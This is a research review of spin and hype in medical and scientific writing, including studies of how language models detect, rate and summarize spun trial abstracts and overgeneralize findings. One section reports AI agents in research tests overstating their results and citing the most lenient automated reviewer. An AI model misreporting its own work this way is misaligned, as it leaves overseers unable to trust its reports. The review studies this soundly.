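The most common forms of spin vary by field. Of the 71 trials in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, 20 used optimistic language about unfavourable results, 12 emphasized secondary outcomes and five claimed equivalence without support. In *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, the most common strategy in the results sections was to compare patients with their own earlier condition instead of with the control group. This is a more basic mistake, and a reader can spot it without knowing much about the treatment.

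### How common spin is

Boutron and colleagues' *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010) examined 72 trials published in December 2006, all with non-significant primary outcomes, and found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts. Later counts in other fields were often similar. Jellison and colleagues found spin in 65 of 116 trials in psychiatry and psychology (56%), according to *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology*. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts*, by Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues (2025), found it in 35 of 66 abstracts in allergy and immunology (53%). A 2017 systematic review of 35 reports on spin included five measurements for the abstracts of trials with non-significant primary outcomes, which ranged from 40% to 68%, with a median of 60.5%.

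Other researchers have found much higher or lower rates of spin. The dentistry researchers found it in 40 of 51 abstracts (78%). Muller and colleagues found it in only 26% of 119 abstracts, 26% of the full texts and 33% of the accompanying infographics (one-page visual summaries). Across every kind of trial in the 2017 review, the share of abstracts with spin ranged from 10% to 84%.

Part of the spread comes from the choice of journals. Muller and colleagues took their trials from the most-cited fifth of journals in each field, and 91% of the trials had been registered in advance in a public database. Within that sample, infographics and full texts in more highly cited journals were slightly less likely to contain spin. Registration may help too, since it makes a change of primary outcome easier to detect. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* found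 spin in 13 of 27 acupuncture trials registered in advance and in 17 of 26 unregistered ones. These numbers are too small to establish whether registration reduces spin, and careful researchers may be more likely to register.

Researchers also look for spin in different places. Some check only the conclusion of the abstract, while others count spin anywhere in the paper. Muller and colleagues found spin in the results sections of 8% of full texts but in the conclusions of 26%, so a rater who read only the results would have missed most of it. Rates also depend on which papers are sampled. *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier study by the same group found exaggeration in about a third of psychiatry abstracts that claimed a treatment worked. Jellison's figure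 of 56% is for trials that missed their primary outcome, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

Some of the disagreement is harder to explain. In cardiology, *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* reports spin in 57% of 93 abstracts, while *Evaluation of “Spin” in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports* reports it in 27% of 66. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The journals and years may differ, but raters agree only moderately, so one team may also have been stricter. I would treat any single percentage as accurate to within a factor of two at best.

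These are all percentages of trials that missed their primary outcome, not of all trials. The lower cardiology figure comes from a sample of 194 trials, of which 66 qualified, so the 18 abstracts with spin make up 9% of the whole sample. In dentistry the equivalent is 40 of 182, or 22%. The 9% and 22% are minimums because raters did not look for spin in the successful trials, but they are a better guide to how common this kind of spin would be in a collection of trial reports given to a language model.

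The evidence that industry funding increases spin is weak. The 2017 review pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies and found spin 1.08 times as common in industry-funded studies as in the rest, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.34. Muller and colleagues found no significant association with industry funding or declared conflicts of interest. As with fulvestrant, this does not prove that there is no difference, and the pooled data are still compatible with an increase of a third. But companies are unlikely to be responsible for most spin. Academic authors also want favourable results, because these are easier to publish, and comparing funders cannot detect the effect of a motive that nearly all authors share.

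### The effect on readers

Boutron and colleagues rewrote the fulvestrant abstract for an experiment, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), that tested whether spin misleads experts. They chose 30 published abstracts of cancer trials that had at least 100 patients each and no significant result on any primary outcome. Two trained evaluators had agreed that each abstract overstated the benefit of the treatment. The researchers wrote a version of each abstract without spin, within 25 words of the original length. They removed titles, authors, journals and treatment names from both versions so that readers could not rely on their existing opinions of a drug.

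They then randomly assigned 150 clinicians to read an abstract with spin and 150 to read one without, and did not tell them what the study was testing. The clinicians should have been hard to mislead, because they were corresponding authors of trial reports, investigators in trials or reviewers of French national grants. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports that 169 of them were in Europe, 77 in the United States and 20 in Canada.

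Clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35) than those who read one without spin. They were also 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article, but rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. The published interval for rigour, −1.13 to 0.05, includes zero, which is inconsistent with the reported P value of 0.034, so the upper limit should probably be −0.05. Ratings of the study's importance and of the need for another trial did not differ significantly.

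The rigour result suggests that some readers noticed a problem and still formed a better opinion of the treatment. It could also mean that a frank conclusion makes a trial look more careful, since the experiment compares two versions and cannot show which of them changed the ratings. It also cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of selecting which results to report. Readers of the rewritten fulvestrant abstract saw the deaths and the time to treatment failure, which were missing from the original. The 0.71-point difference combines both effects, and the lower end of its interval is close to zero.

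A later trial in Japan changed less of the text and had a different result. In *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 622 primary care physicians to read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. Where an abstract failed to report the primary outcome properly, the researchers added the missing information to both versions so that a careful reader could notice the exaggeration. The overstatement had no significant effect on how beneficial the physicians thought the treatment was. The upper end of the confidence interval was 0.42 points, so a rise as large as Boutron's 0.71 is unlikely. Physicians rated the conclusions without overstatement as 0.97 points more valid.

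Spin may work partly by hiding the primary result, but Boutron and colleagues counted the published fulvestrant abstract as spun even though it includes both the hazard ratio and the P value. The two experiments also used different abstracts and different kinds of doctor. The Japanese physicians were volunteers, about a tenth of those invited, and were probably keener on research than most.

Tsujimoto and colleagues reanalysed the Japanese data to find out which physicians recognized the overstatements. Of the 286 physicians who read an overstated conclusion and completed the survey, 159 gave it less than five out of ten for validity. Those who had led clinical research had about three times the odds of doing so, and the odds fell by a third with every ten years since graduation. But the experienced researchers also rated conclusions without overstatement lower than other physicians did.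 Some of their apparent skill at recognizing spin is therefore general suspicion, which would be useful to check for in a language model too.

Patients seem to be more easily swayed than clinicians. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) showed patients and caregivers news stories about drug studies, with or without spin. Spin raised their ratings of the benefit by 1.7 points for studies done before any human trial, 1.8 for early trials without random assignment, and 2.3 for later randomized trials. These effects are more than twice as large as the one on cancer clinicians. News stories differ from abstracts in many ways, so the readers' lack of training may not fully explain the difference. Yun and colleagues asked language models Boutron's questions about the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts, which allows a more direct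 comparison with the clinicians.

### Dishonesty, enthusiasm or bad statistics

Some spin may simply be bad statistics. Many researchers misunderstand what a non-significant result means, and some of their mistakes make the treatment look worse. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* covers 94 reports of trials whose authors did not claim a difference between treatments. For 54% of the comparisons, the authors concluded that there was no benefit, which is a stronger claim than a lack of significance can support. Although 84% of the reports gave both confidence intervals and P values, only three mentioned uncertainty in their conclusions. An author who writes "no benefit" after P = 0.43 and one who writes "as effective as" may both be mistaking a lack of significance for evidence of no difference.

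Even researchers who study spin can treat a non-significant difference as no difference. Muller and colleagues conclude that spin is no more prevalent in infographics than in abstracts, because the difference between 33% and 26% was not significant. But their confidence interval is compatible with the odds of spin being up to 2.4 times as high in infographics. They have no treatment to promote, and seem to have followed a common habit of scientific writing.

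Bad statistics could account for the words "as effective as" in the fulvestrant paper, but it doesn't explain well why the results left out of the abstract were less flattering than the ones included. Honest enthusiasm explains that better, since authors who believe in a drug will naturally find the encouraging results more interesting, and an abstract has little space. CancerNetwork's *Fulvestrant Compares Favorably to Anastrozole in Two Clinical Trials* reports that Osborne, presenting the trial at a conference, said fulvestrant "is as effective as" anastrozole on primary and secondary end points. He might have said this out of conviction or to promote the drug.

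A single paper does not reveal whether its spin was deliberate, and counts of spin across many papers do not either, because raters look only for mistakes that help the treatment. If authors were merely bad at statistics, their mistakes should hurt new treatments about as often as they help them. To test this, someone would have to code the same trials for mistakes in both directions. Even if the favourable mistakes clearly predominated, that would show only that authors as a group lean towards good news, not which of them knew their reports were misleading.

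To recognize spin, a language model needs to find the primary outcome, interpret the result and compare it with the conclusion, which takes some statistics but hardly any psychology. Inferring the motive usually takes outside evidence, such as the company emails about Neurontin. If a model given only the trial report answers that the authors wanted to promote the drug, it is probably relying on a generalization about drug companies. If industry-funded studies are only about 1.08 times as likely as other studies to contain spin, that generalization would help little in predicting which abstracts contain it during pretraining.

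## How language models read and retell spun results

Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts from Boutron's experiment with clinicians. They asked each model whether an abstract contained spin, asked it the same questions the clinicians had answered, and had it summarize the abstract for a child. Seven of the models were commercial systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight were general models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 3, and seven were downloadable models adapted for medicine.

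### Recognizing spin and rating the treatment

The prompt for the detection task included an explanation of spin, with emphasis on a secondary outcome as an example, and a yes-or-no question about whether the abstract contained it. Half of the abstracts did, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The models averaged 67% accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 97% (58 of 60), followed by GPT-4o Mini with 85%. The models near 50% gave every abstract the same answer.

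The ratings, from 0 to 10, were responses to a separate prompt that did not mention spin. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for the spun versions than for the others.

| Readers | Spin detected correctly | Benefit of treatment | Rigour | Importance | Interest in full text | Interest in another trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | not tested | 0.71 | −0.59 | −0.38 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
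| All 22 models | 67% | 3.38 | 0.28 | 1.26 | 2.21 | 2.96 |
| Commercial models | 75% | 3.09 | 0.37 | 1.29 | 2.81 | 3.30 |
| General open models | 64% | 3.61 | 0.29 | 1.46 | 2.31 | 2.62 |
| Medical open models | 63% | 3.41 | 0.17 | 1.02 | 1.48 | 3.03 |

Spin raised the models' benefit ratings nearly five times as much as the clinicians', and each of the 22 models shifted more than the clinicians did. Unlike the clinicians, the models on average also rated the spun trials as slightly more rigorous.

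Gullibility accounts for only part of the 3.38 points, because the two versions of an abstract sometimes contain different results. In one pair, about a test for precancerous changes in the cervix, the spun version reports that adding the new method found more cases among women with mildly abnormal smears (14.4% against 11.4%), while the version without spin gives the non-significant comparison for the whole trial (21.8% against 19.9%). A reader who sees only the first comparison has some reason to be more optimistic. But the clinicians had the same texts, so this does not explain why the models shifted so much more. Nor did the clinicians' shift look small because they all gave ratings near the middle of the scale, since the confidence interval around their 0.71 points implies that their ratings had a standard deviation of almost three points.

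### Why recognizing spin was not enough

Models that detected spin well did not reliably discount it. GPT-4o Mini, the second-best detector, was among the eight models whose benefit ratings rose most. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the four whose ratings rose least, but its ratings still shifted more than the clinicians' did.

The two prompts call for different work. To detect spin, a model has to compare the conclusion with the primary outcome. It can answer the question about benefit from the conclusion alone, and in most papers that is a sensible shortcut, because most conclusions match the results. Yun and colleagues also told the models to give no explanations, so each model had to produce its score without first writing down any reasoning. The score came from

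p(score | abstract, question)

and nothing in the question prompted the comparison that would have exposed the spin. When the researchers had the model give its verdict on spin first and its score second, in a single answer, the score came from

p(score | abstract, question, verdict)

and the average shift fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. The difference in rigour ratings became −0.64, close to the clinicians' −0.59. This resembles the result with Llama-3.1-8B, which predicted a character's actions much better after a reminder of what the character knew.

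Yun and colleagues tried two other prompts, which told the model whether the abstract contained spin. The shift was 1.94 points with the correct label and 2.59 with the model's own earlier judgement. These results are harder to interpret because the prompts also told the models to be more sceptical of an abstract with spin. A model that subtracted 1.4 points from its rating of every abstract labelled as having spin, regardless of what the trial found, would also have produced the 1.94-point shift.

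The joint prompt included the same advice about scepticism, but the model had to decide where to apply it. Equal suspicion of every abstract would lower both scores and leave the gap between them unchanged, unless the lower score had no room to fall. In the cervical test example, GPT-4o Mini's score fell from 7 to 4 for the spun version and from 3 to 2 for the unspun one. The model seems to have distinguished between them, although it needed a prompt that defined spin and told it what to do about it.

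### Models with extra medical training

Models with further training on medical text detected spin about as well as the general open models (63% against 64%) and shifted almost as much in response to it (3.41 points against 3.61). If papers taught models either to go along with spin or to see through it, the medical models would probably have differed more from the general ones.

The comparison between medical and general models is the study's closest test of what models learn from papers, but it is only suggestive. The general models had also learned from scientific papers, so the groups differ in how much medical text they were trained on, not in whether they were trained on papers at all. They also differ in their underlying models and sizes. Medical training does not always involve papers either; AlpaCare's developers, for instance, trained it on medical instructions and answers. The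 medical group's average also combines very different results. AlpaCare shifted the most of all 22 models, while BioMistral and BioMedGPT shifted the least.

BioMistral is more informative because its developers made it by further training Mistral, a general model, on papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. Of the 22 models, spin raised Mistral's ratings the seventh most and BioMistral's the second least. BioMistral's smaller increase could mean that the additional papers made it more sceptical, or that it gives similar scores to everything it reads.

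Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested slightly different versions of the same two models on a narrower task. The models had to judge whether a trial's planned primary outcome matched an outcome reported later. "Glycaemic control", for example, matches HbA1c, a blood-sugar measure, so a larger medical vocabulary should help. On 2,496 pairs, BioMistral scored 0.73 and Mistral 0.69 on F1, which penalises both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1. With a second prompt, which told the models to reject partial matches, Mistral scored 0.74 and BioMistral 0.71, so any benefit from BioMistral's training on extra papers was small enough for a change of prompt to reverse.

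### Conclusions that misled a stronger model

Windisch (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, used three OpenAI models to classify 250 cancer trials by whether they had met their primary outcome. The trials came from seven leading journals, and each had two groups of patients and one primary outcome. Two researchers established that 146 trials had met that outcome and 104 had not. The models classified each trial first from the conclusion of the abstract alone and later from the whole abstract. Windisch reasoned that if a model classified a failed trial correctly from the whole abstract but as a success from the conclusion, the conclusion might contain spin.

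The strongest model, o1, which reasons through a problem before answering, classified 92% of the trials correctly from the conclusions alone and 97% from the title and abstract. GPT-4o improved from 87% to 93%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 87% to 90%. From the conclusions alone, o1 misclassified about 12 of the 104 failed trials as successes, and it corrected ten of these given the whole abstract.

Six of the ten conclusions left out the primary outcome. One reported an improvement in a subgroup, and another listed several outcomes without making clear which was primary. The last two were false alarms, because they stated plainly which treatment did better, but o1 did not know that it was the control treatment. In a comparison sample of ten failed trials that o1 had classified correctly, only one conclusion left out the result for the whole trial.

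The abstracts of only about one failed trial in ten misled o1, although trained raters often find spin in around half of such abstracts. The method detects spin that hides the failure of the primary outcome, but not an enthusiastic conclusion that also reports the failure. The prompt also defined a positive trial as one that met its primary outcome, which directed the models to the result that spin tends to obscure. Unlike Yun and colleagues, Windisch left in the names of the treatments. The trials dated from 2005 to 2023, so some of the results may already have been in the models' training data.

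The improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1 suggests that stronger models are less swayed by a misleading conclusion, at least when the prompt tells them what to look for. But the version of o1 tested dates from December 2024, and the models Yun and colleagues tested are about as old or older. The 3.38-point shift is therefore a poor estimate for the models of late 2026, many of which reason at length before they answer. The joint prompt made the older models do a little of this.

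### Spin and overgeneralization in summaries

In their third task, Yun and colleagues had the 22 models summarize each abstract for a fifth-grade reader. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o Mini then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. Claude rated the treatments' benefit 2.47 points higher when the summarized abstract was spun, and GPT-4o Mini rated it 3.59 points higher. The difference depended much more on which model rated the summaries than on which model wrote them.

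Some summaries carried over a spun report's emphasis along with its facts. OpenBioLLM 70B's summary of a spun report on a trial in patients with brain tumours began with the finding that the treatment had not helped them live longer or stay independent. It then added that the treatment had made the tumours less likely to return and had led to fewer deaths from their spread. The same model's summary of the version without spin concluded that the treatment was no better than observation "for most outcomes". Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B did worse with a leukaemia trial. Its summary stated that the medicine had not really changed how long patients lived, but later that it was "a good thing for survival".

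No parents or children read these summaries, and the two models that rated them were susceptible to spin, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. But spin in news stories swayed patients in Boutron's later experiments, so lay readers would probably not correct for spin in the summaries. Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models that wrote the summaries had amplified the spin or only passed it on.

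Amplification is easier to see in a study of how far summaries extend a paper's claims. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They classed a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things instead of those in the study, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who did not know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them. Agreement was high (kappas from 0.79 to 0.95).

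In one abstract, the authors concluded that either of two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people on specified other treatments, but had no effect on body mass index. A summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary left out the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

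Such changes were common. Across all the abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the originals. Experts had already summarized the full articles for physicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and their conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

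When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion roughly doubled. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this.

Their data also make it possible to check whether models narrow conclusions as well as broaden them, which studies of spin in human writing rarely do. Of the 100 medical abstracts that the newer models summarized, 80 had narrow conclusions and 20 had broad ones. A model that changed the breadth of conclusions at random should broaden about the same share of the 80 narrow ones as it narrows of the 20 broad ones.

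| Model, with a simple request for a summary | Narrow conclusions made broad (of 80) | Broad conclusions made narrow (of 20) | Summaries with broad conclusions | The same, after a request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) | 41% | not tested |
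| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) | 40% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) | 31% | 24% |

LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o clearly tended towards broader claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's changes look much more like random error, though the comparison is rough because there were only 20 broad abstracts.

A summary can broaden a claim without making it more favourable. One summary changed the finding that coffee "did not" cause more premature heartbeats to "does not". Peters and Chin-Yee counted this as broadening, though it doesn't promote anything. They did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. The dulaglutide summary is closer to spin, because what it left out made the drug look better. The study shows that most of these models dropped the limits on scientific claims, but it gives weaker evidence that they made treatments look good.

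### When models write the papers

Language models can also write boldly or cautiously on request. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, extracted the methods and results from 8,485 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. They had a model write 30 abstracts for each paper in the manner of different characters, from a "Sleep-Deprived PhD Student" to well-known researchers. GPT-4o then judged which of two abstracts made the stronger claims. From many such comparisons the researchers gave every style a strength π, so that the probability of style A beating style B is

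π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The most cautious character made stronger claims than the authors' own abstracts in 14% of comparisons, and the boldest did so in 94%. All 30 versions were based on the same findings, so the results a model reports do not determine its wording.

Qiu and colleagues also used the 30 versions to measure how strong the claims were in the authors' own abstracts. These claims have become much stronger since 2023, and the recent abstracts with the strongest claims showed the most signs of AI writing. The researchers conclude that AI assistance is largely responsible for the rise. That is plausible, but authors who are keen to sell their work may also be keener to use AI, and the measures of claim strength and AI writing may again be picking up the same showy words.

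More recent evidence comes from AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In the paper's method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated what they had found.

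These models are far more capable than those in the studies of summaries, so greater ability has evidently not eliminated overstatement. However, these agents were reporting on their own work, as researchers do when they write up a failed trial, rather than summarizing someone else's claims.

In a similar test, agents hedged as well as overclaimed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' work on both questions and rejected it. When criticized, the agents added caveats but kept to the same unpromising approach. One reviewer found the writing "dense and heavily hedged", according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, and reviewers also objected to unsupported conclusions. The agents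 consulted several automated reviewers, gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports.

A paper can therefore be full of hedges and still claim too much. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise found that broad claims in summaries often came with words such as "may" and "suggests". The models reproduced the cautious wording of scientific papers without using it to show how far readers can rely on a result.

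### Papers, human approval or plain error

Models could have learned overstatement from scientific papers. Spin is common enough in reports of failed trials for a model to learn it. Scientists also make broad claims. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and note that models often adopt this style in summaries.

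The summaries of medical abstracts fit this explanation only if the models learned from more than medical journals. Broad conclusions appeared in 89% of these summaries but only 20% of the originals. The other 100 abstracts in the study came from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 88 of them had broad conclusions. A model that had learned from these how scientists in general state their findings might well write about medicine the same way. It could also have learned to do so from news stories and press releases, which have a similar purpose to the summaries.

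The papers that models learn from explain the differences between models less well, since all the developers can draw on much the same scientific literature. With the simple prompt, 51% of LLaMA 2's summaries of the medical abstracts had broad conclusions, against 89% of LLaMA 3.3's. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that later training causes such differences. If people who rate a model's answers prefer confident and widely applicable ones, training on their ratings will make the model drop qualifications. Other researchers have found that such training can make models express unwarranted confidence. Peters and Chin-Yee also point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a preview, broadened fewer conclusions than ChatGPT-4o. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had already trained the preview on human feedback. Anthropic trains its Claude models on human feedback too, and their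 summaries stayed closest to the originals, so if raters' preferences are the cause, the effect depends a good deal on which answers the raters prefer.

Plain error certainly explains some of the results. The models that gave every abstract the same answer were not responding to spin, and o1 misjudged two trials only because it confused the treatment with the control. Random mistakes cannot explain why LLaMA 3.3 broadened 89% of the narrow conclusions and narrowed only 10% of the broad ones. But some honest mistakes do favour one direction. An agent that tries 20 variants of a method and reports the best will usually overestimate it, even if its training never rewarded exaggeration, because the best result is partly due to luck.

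The explanation is probably a mixture that varies with the task. The shift in benefit ratings can be explained by little more than a tendency to accept a paper's conclusions, which a model could learn from honest papers. For broad summaries, later training is the more likely cause, because the models differ so much. For the agents' write-ups, none of the three explanations has been ruled out.

Researchers could separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training by having the same model summarize the same abstracts before and after developers trained it on human ratings. They could also show raters pairs of summaries that differ only in how broad the claims are. If raters preferred the narrower ones, their approval would be a much less plausible explanation for models' broad claims.

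To isolate the effect of papers, researchers could train two copies of a partly trained model further on the same trial reports, one with the published abstracts and the other with the spin removed from them. The method of Qiu and colleagues could produce many such rewritten abstracts, though researchers would have to check that the results had not changed. OLMo would be a suitable model because its developers have published its training data and procedure. Scientific articles make up just over 2% of that data, according to Ajdovec and colleagues. If only the copy trained on the spun abstracts then spun new results, the spin would have come from the papers.

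Researchers could repeat an agent's best experiment several times before the write-up, which would remove most of the luck from its result. They could then give the agent the records of two equally unsuccessful projects, its own and another agent's, and compare how it reports them. If it overstated only its own results, that would suggest its training rewarded it for appearing to succeed.

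## Promotional words in NIH grants and the papers that follow

Hype is easier to count than spin. To find spin, a reader has to compare a conclusion with the trial's main outcome, but a computer can search millions of texts for words such as "novel" and "groundbreaking" without checking what the studies found. The largest counts come from research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Its archive lists grants and the papers that came out of them, so researchers can look for the same words in grant applications and published results.

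### How 139 adjectives made the list

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, compared the abstracts of grant applications that the NIH funded in 1985 with those from 2020. They looked only at adjectives, the words writers most often use to evaluate things, and found 1,888 that had become significantly more or less common. Millar, a linguist, and Budgell, a biomedical researcher, removed technical terms and names, then read how applicants had used each remaining word in 2020, going through hundreds of sentences for the common ones.

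They applied the deletion test behind the definition of hype to each sentence, asking whether an editor could remove or replace the adjective without losing information. One applicant wrote that "development of novel radiosensitizing agents is of crucial importance". Agents that have yet to be developed are bound to be new, and "crucial" adds little to "importance", so both adjectives count as hype. They listed a word if more than 30% of its uses were promotional. The two coders agreed well (a kappa of 0.82) and ended up with 139 adjectives. These include "stellar" and "robust", but also "dire" and "devastating", since applicants can promote a project by making the problem sound terrible.

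The 30% threshold lets many ordinary uses into the counts. For example, "significant" usually means "important" in a grant application, but in a journal abstract it mostly refers to statistical significance. The list is also biased towards recently popular words, because the coders read sentences from 2020 and could not have recognized a promotional word that applicants had stopped using by then. This bias probably exaggerates the rise in hype a little.

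### Large percentages and small numbers

Across 901,717 grant abstracts from 1985 to 2020, 130 of the 139 adjectives became more common, by 1,378% on average. That average gives every word equal weight, so rare words with very large percentage increases dominate it. "Sustainable", for example, occurred only once in 1985 and rose by 25,157%. Together the 130 words gained 7,690 uses per million words of text, while the other nine lost 686.

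*Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports about 6,000 promotional words per million in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020, slightly more than double. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives the increase as over 1,300%, which is too high by a factor of about ten. The same four researchers worked on both papers, so this is probably a mistake, but it makes the opening of the second paper more striking.

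Adjectives overall made up about 104,000 of every million words in both years, so applicants seem to have replaced plainer adjectives with promotional ones. The share of grant abstracts with at least one word from the list rose from 72% to 97%.

Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, then searched for the same words in 2,394,480 journal abstracts from NIH-funded research. This time 133 of them became more common, and together they gained 5,335 uses per million words. For an abstract of 250 words, that comes to

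250 × 5,335 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3

more promotional words than in 1985. Subtracting the six words that declined hardly changes the result. "Novel" gained the most, with 524 uses per million. "Scalable" had the largest percentage increase, 19,964%, but gained only 22 uses per million, or one in about 180 abstracts of that length.

One extra adjective in an abstract is hard for a reader to notice, but training a language model to predict the next word in millions of abstracts rewards it for matching even small changes in how often authors use a word.

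### Did the grants change the papers?

For 128 of the 139 adjectives, the trend in papers correlated significantly with the trend in grants. Millar and colleagues suggest that hype in applications partly causes hype in papers, because researchers reuse the wording that won them funding. They cite an estimate that a biomedical researcher spends 20 to 34 days on each application, so it is plausible that few would throw away text that had already worked.

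The correlations are weak evidence that wording moves from grant applications to papers, though. Two quantities that both rise steadily for 35 years will be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. Papers usually appear some years after the application, so if the wording moved from one to the other, the trend in papers should lag behind. Millar and colleagues compared grants and papers only within the same year, so they did not test for a lag. They also did not compare individual applications with the papers that came from them.

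The NIH may have influenced both. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, a follow-up to the grant study, searched 16,495 of the agency's funding announcements and found 138 of the 139 words. Their total frequency in the announcements rose by 41% between 1992 and 2020. For 55 of them, the trend correlated with the one in grant applications, though in a few cases the two moved in opposite directions. In one announcement from 2020, the NIH asks how applicants will keep up "creative, groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research". NIH reviewers also score proposals for innovation and significance, so an applicant who calls a project innovative may be addressing a review criterion more than boasting.

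The same words have also become more common in research with weaker ties to the NIH. *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts* found that the average number of words from the list rose from 1.1 per abstract in 1985 to 2.6 in 2020, across 112,916 abstracts. Cunningham and colleagues found steady growth since 2000 in all 23 of the fields they examined, from medicine to philosophy, so NIH grants can't be the whole explanation. Growing competition for jobs and readers would increase hype in grants and papers at the same time, and so would a general change in the language. "Novel" appeared in 36% of grant abstracts in 2020, and Millar and colleagues think it may be coming to mean only "new".

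Following individual researchers would be a better test. If the same person's papers contained more hype when the grant application behind them was more promotional, it would be much more convincing that researchers reuse wording from their applications.

### Praise, money and new ideas

The archive contains only successful applications, so it can't show whether hype helps to win grants. Peng and colleagues studied both funded and rejected applications, including 13,520 to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 from one American university to the NIH and the National Science Foundation. After adjusting for the applicants' earlier publications, citations and grants, among other things, they found that each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46% higher odds of funding at the Danish foundation. Qiu and colleagues looked only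 at biomedical applications, probably many of the same ones, and found increases of 47% for the foundation and 51% for the NIH.

A percentage point is a large difference, however. In a typical application about one word in a hundred is promotional, so adding a point means doubling the hype. The raw gap between winners and losers was tiny. Promotional words made up 0.93% of the text in funded NIH applications and 0.89% in rejected ones, a difference of three or four words in an application of average length. The standard deviation was about 0.4 points, and a difference of that size would multiply the odds by

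1.51^0.4 ≈ 1.18

This would raise a 20% chance of funding to about 23% if the words caused the difference. They may not have, since applicants with better ideas may write about them more enthusiastically, and experienced applicants may know both how to design a strong project and which words the funder likes.

Brian Uzzi, a co-author of both studies, believes that promotional words help reviewers notice good ideas. In Kellogg Insight's *Unique. Revolutionary. Fundamental. A Little Hype Can Help Scientists Win Grants* (2024), he recommends that scientists use more of them when they seek support for innovative research. His argument relies on a measure of innovativeness based on the journals that a proposal cites. For every pair of journals in the reference list, the researchers calculated

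z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Here "observed" is how often earlier papers cited the two journals together, and "expected" is how often they would have done so with the citations shuffled at random. A negative z means an unusual combination. A proposal's score is the median of its negative z values with the sign reversed, so a higher score means a more unusual mixture of sources.

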